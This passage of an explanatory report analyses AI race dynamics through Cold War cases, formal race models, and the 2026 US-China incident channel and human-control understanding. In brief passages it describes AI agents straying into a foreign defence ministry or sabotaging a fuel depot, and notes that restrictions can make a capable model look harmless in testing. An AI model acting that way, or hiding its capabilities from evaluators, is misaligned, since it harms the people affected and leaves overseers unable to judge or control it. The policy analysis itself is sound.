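The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts predicted that the Soviet force would grow to hundreds of missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

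American satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers, and the true number was probably four. In October a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was far ahead. The Soviet bluff about missile numbers had backfired, because it had encouraged an American build-up and the satellites had then exposed it. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for the real gap.

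Even with better information, the United States continued its build-up and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the American lead was larger than the country had planned or needed, and blamed uncertainty about what the Soviet Union would do.

#### The Soviet biological programme

President Nixon ended the American programme for offensive biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, which at its height employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. An accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments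 learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Some of the programme's leaders believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, one of them, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he stopped believing this only after visiting disused American facilities in 1991. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to suggest to Moscow that a secret American programme continued. It is unclear whether Soviet leaders took the suggestion seriously or would have gone ahead with their own programme anyway.

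In this case the United States overestimated Soviet good faith. It did not lose a war as a result, and the Soviet Union never used the weapons in one. But a government that knew only the history of the missile gap would have been badly prepared for a rival that kept developing weapons in secret after its opponent had stopped.

### How the cases entered AI debates

People who distrust talk of an AI race usually cite the German bomb and the missile gap. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, used both in *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay focuses on Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear analyst who had believed in the missile gap until he learned the new estimate. Both men were intelligent and well informed, yet they helped speed up races against opponents who were far behind. Belfield was writing for people who might join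 an AI project because they too believed they were in a race.

Others take the Manhattan Project as a model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would end up running a similar project to build superintelligence. Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AI as capable as people. This use of the history draws on the project's size and success but leaves out the evidence in the Strasbourg papers that Germany was not close to having a bomb. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, replied that the assumptions behind such a race also make it dangerous, because if superintelligence would give its owner total dominance, rivals have a strong reason to stop the project by force.

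The Dreadnought race suggests that a leading power that introduces a revolutionary technology may make its own older advantages obsolete. If AI models can find software flaws with little effort, an agency that spent twenty years collecting exploits and training experts could lose much of its lead over a newcomer with good models.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest example for those who think an AI agreement without inspections would be worthless. In biology, as in AI, the same laboratory can do both harmless and forbidden work. The comparison is limited because Soviet scientists could hide fermenters inside ordinary-looking institutes, while large datacentres are easy to find, even if it is not easy to find out what they are used for.

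These cases are better evidence of how governments go wrong than of how often they do, because they are not a random sample. People remember the arms races in which someone made a spectacular mistake, so a writer who wants to show that fear of falling behind is usually wrong can easily find two good examples.

### A model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

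A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, full enmity, and complete knowledge of each other. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the follower can win by choosing anything below 0.7. It would rather run a 30 per cent risk of disaster than lose. The leader has to reduce safety until the follower can no longer gain by undercutting it, which happens at 0.2. The result is an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the follower's capability were only 0.2, the leader could be completely safe and still win. For two teams the rule is

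s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the lead.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity usually increase the danger. They also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, a result they called surprising. For two teams, the model gives these probabilities of disaster.

| Maximum capability and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
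|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, every increase in knowledge raises the risk. A team that knows nothing assumes that the gap might be large in either direction, so cutting safety a little would seldom change who wins. Once both capabilities are public, two teams that turn out to be close have a strong reason to cut safety. In the second row, knowing one's own capability is still worse than knowing nothing, but also revealing the rival's capability lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent, because a team with a comfortable lead learns that it can be careful and still expect to win.

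Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined these opposing effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their main change was to let the weaker performer win sometimes. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. A common formula for contests raises each side's performance to a power. Under this formula, a team that performs 20 per cent better wins 55 per cent of the time if the power is 1 and 97 per cent if it is 20. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, in which the slightest lead always wins.

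They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public information about capabilities adds much to the danger only in highly decisive ones. In a less decisive race, a team that finds a close rival gains little by cutting corners, so the reassurance of finding a distant one matters more.

A race to build better hacking tools has no final winner. If China's model finds somewhat fewer flaws than America's, it is still useful. In this kind of competition, the qualified result gives little reason to hide capabilities from a rival. The original warning applies better to a race for superintelligence, if the competitors believe that the first to finish will take everything. That belief would be enough to make them cut back on safety, whether or not it is true.

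### Whether to call it a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that calling AI development a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. A government that thinks it is in a race may skimp on precautions and treat discussion with the other side as disloyal. Its rival hears talk of a race and speeds up, which makes the race real. They also warned about the consequences of a real race and about what the winner might do with its power. They preferred to describe AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

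Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objected to the label for different reasons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that military spending on AI was far too small a part of defence budgets to count as an arms race, and that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He still feared that competition would lead armed forces to field systems before testing them properly, and to automate more decisions to keep up with each other's speed. Military spending on AI has grown a great deal since then, which weakens his argument about budgets but not his argument that AI is a general-purpose technology.

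Those who think the competition must be won have good evidence that it exists. American and Chinese models are close enough for each side to worry about the other, and Washington restricts chip exports to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he described American laboratories as "our shield" against foreign AI and the attacks it makes possible (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*).

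Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead improves safety, because a country can slow down at the dangerous moment if it is well ahead, but not if a rival is two months behind. Armstrong's model supports this argument, since the leader's safety in the model is proportional to its lead. But the model's leader automatically uses its whole lead for safety. A real government might use it to get further ahead, especially if officials keep saying that the lead itself is the protection.

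Scharre's claim about budgets could be false even if Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh are right that talk of a race makes agreement harder. A government can also race without using the word, as the Soviet biologists did. The more useful questions are which capability the two sides are competing over, how much a small lead in it is worth, and whether either would slow down if the other did.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

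Some of the companies in the race asked for a way to slow it. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment.

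The two companies thus acted alone on inspection but not on speed. The race models would predict this, because a company that lets inspectors in loses little ground to its rivals, while one that stops for three months could lose its place. Both also have an interest in rules that smaller competitors would find expensive.

Trump did not accept the case for new limits. When he met Xi Jinping in Washington that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has since declared that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general.) But in Shenzhen in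 November he said, "we have to watch it". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) cites his remark to NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails.

A short pause need not give up the American lead. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, and their developers kept the same pace, a three-month American pause would leave a four-month lead. Trump's objection is stronger against a long pause, or one that China could use to overtake the United States while promising to join, than against inspections and testing, which can go on while development continues.

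Opposition to racing has been more radical in Congress. VOA quoted Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Wang also co-wrote the 2025 proposal to restrain AI projects by threatening sabotage.

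### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have reached two understandings since September. They concern accidents and human control, and neither limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

#### The incident channel

During Xi's state visit, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word. However, the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". The American text said the next talks were due by November. The Chinese text said in November, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

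Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the talks. They had held a first session during trade negotiations on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

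Some compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The scope was still unclear in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

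A working channel would help most with accidents that are hard to explain afterwards. If an agent from a Veskan company strays into Tarn's defence ministry, Veska could report it before Tarn finds it, and an early confession is more believable than a denial. But Veska can report only what it knows. The main objection in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin's essay for Project Syndicate, is that neither US nor Chinese companies currently supply the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary White House accord with the leading companies commits them to fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for reporting them. China has stronger powers over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI safety among several agencies,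 with no central body.

If a spy service's AI agent goes astray, the service might use the channel to report it as a company's mistake. A few false reports like this would make honest ones less useful. The channel therefore reduces the risk of accidental escalation most when the agent is in fact privately owned, as in the Australian case.

What the channel shares also matters. In Armstrong's model, the dangerous information is about capabilities, and accident reports reveal fairly little about those. Sharing testing methods could reveal more, since a method designed to catch a particular ability suggests that someone has seen that ability.

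#### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives a second version from the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relied on the same remarks, so these reports share one source.

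The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's report, carried by People's Daily Online as *Xi meets Trump in China's Shenzhen* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions, and it attributes the statement to Xi, whereas Bessent described an agreement. The United States had still not published its own account the day after the talks, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the meeting.

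The two versions are compatible, but China has not publicly confirmed the American one. A narrower precedent came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording is imprecise. His first sentence covers any military decision that AI makes, while the ban on autonomy covers only major actions. If a sabotage agent stops the pumps at a naval fuel depot, the agent's owner might not consider that major, but the fleet that needs the fuel would. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets is involved in every attack, even if software chooses when and how to carry out each one.

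Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out nine days after the meeting. No means of verifying it is publicly known, and verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. An inspector can count missiles, but a missile that waits for a human order looks the same as one that does not, and an operator could change the setting after the inspector has left. Records of who approved each strike would be better evidence, but no armed force would willingly show them to its main rival. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar verification problem, but unlike the understanding, it has an agreed text.

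The understanding may still be worth having, because a public promise gives officers and officials on both sides something to cite when they object to removing the human from a decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an opponent. He thought that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Liao also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without these, it is hard to tell which decisions most need a person.

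Competition continued alongside both understandings. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through datacentres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He has a point, since rivals can agree on how to avoid an accident while still trying to beat each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles.

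### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear weapons have had the most influence on how people think about military AI, and some of what governments learned from them applies to AI too. For example, a direct line between capitals can prevent a misunderstanding whatever the weapon. But several of the methods that eventually made the nuclear race more predictable depended on features that AI lacks.

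Governments owned nuclear weapons, and after 1946 American law put the weapons and the material for them under state control, so a president who signed an agreement could carry it out. By contrast, private companies build the leading AI models in the United States, sell them to the public and may know about a new capability before any official does. Lee and Hedlin report that the American government's main AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. A government with so little testing capacity would have trouble assuring a rival that its companies were complying with an agreement.

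A warhead is also hard to copy. Soviet spies obtained details of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, and its first test came four years after the American one. Someone who steals the files of a trained AI model can use it as soon as they have enough chips, and developers of open models give the files away. Such easy copying weakens any agreement that limits who may have a capability. It also weakens the argument for racing, because a lead may not be worth much extra risk if a thief can quickly copy the model. Chips are the part of AI most like plutonium because they are scarce and hard to make, which is why export controls on them have become so important.

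Satellites ended the missile gap because launch sites are large and don't move, but a photograph can't show how well an AI model can hack. A government could let outsiders test a model, but it would choose which one to submit and could leave the model's restrictions on. Those restrictions can make a capable model look harmless, as they did in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5.

AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. The first American-Soviet talks to limit strategic arms took 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972, and the missiles at the end were much like those at the start. At the rate AISI estimated early in 2026, the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete would grow more than eightyfold in 30 months, so a limit that made sense when talks opened would mean little by the time anyone signed it. An agreement on AI would need a way to change its limits without a new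 treaty each time.

Even on nuclear weapons, agreement is now scarce. On the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no arms control talks. China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A country that believes it is behind in AI could give the same reason for refusing to limit its models.
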